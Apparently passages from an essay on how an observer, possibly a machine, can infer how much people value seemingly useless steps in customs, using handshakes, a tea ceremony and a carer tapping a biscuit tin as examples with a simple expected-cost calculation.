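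Two business partners shake hands before a meeting. The handshake contributes nothing to the contract, but a partner who skipped it might seem rude or hostile. A machine that treated the handshake as always required would cause offence where people bow, and might insist on it when one partner had flu. If their aim is to show respect, another greeting will do, provided both partners understand it.

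Discarding steps that look useless is a mistake in at least three of the four cases, because the person wants more than the visible result or the step does something the observer hasn't seen. Treating the steps as sacred is also a mistake, because people replace or give up most of them when circumstances change.

#### How much a step is worth

People can follow a norm faithfully without treating it as an unconditional end. Keupp and colleagues found that children copied a useless action less when it would destroy something the experimenter valued. An observer who had seen only the harmless version might have concluded that the children would perform the action whatever the consequences.

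Consistent behaviour shows only the minimum an action is worth to a person. If a girl always taps a box when tapping takes her two seconds, then tapping, or whatever she hopes to gain from it, is worth at least two seconds to her. It might be worth three seconds or much more. To find an upper limit, an observer has to see her stop tapping when it takes longer.

Giving up the tapping wouldn't show that it was only a means, either. The host of the tea ceremony would presumably stop if a guest fainted, even though she values the ceremony for itself. Whether something is a final end is a separate question from how much a person would sacrifice for it.

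Suppose tapping the lid of the biscuit tin takes the carer one unit of trouble, and leaving out taps the old man values does him ten units of harm. She should then tap if there is more than a 10% chance that he values the taps. In the invented example, the chance was already 23% after one opening, although a false belief was more than twice as likely. But if the taps would break something worth fifty units to somebody else, she should leave them out even if she is certain that he values them.
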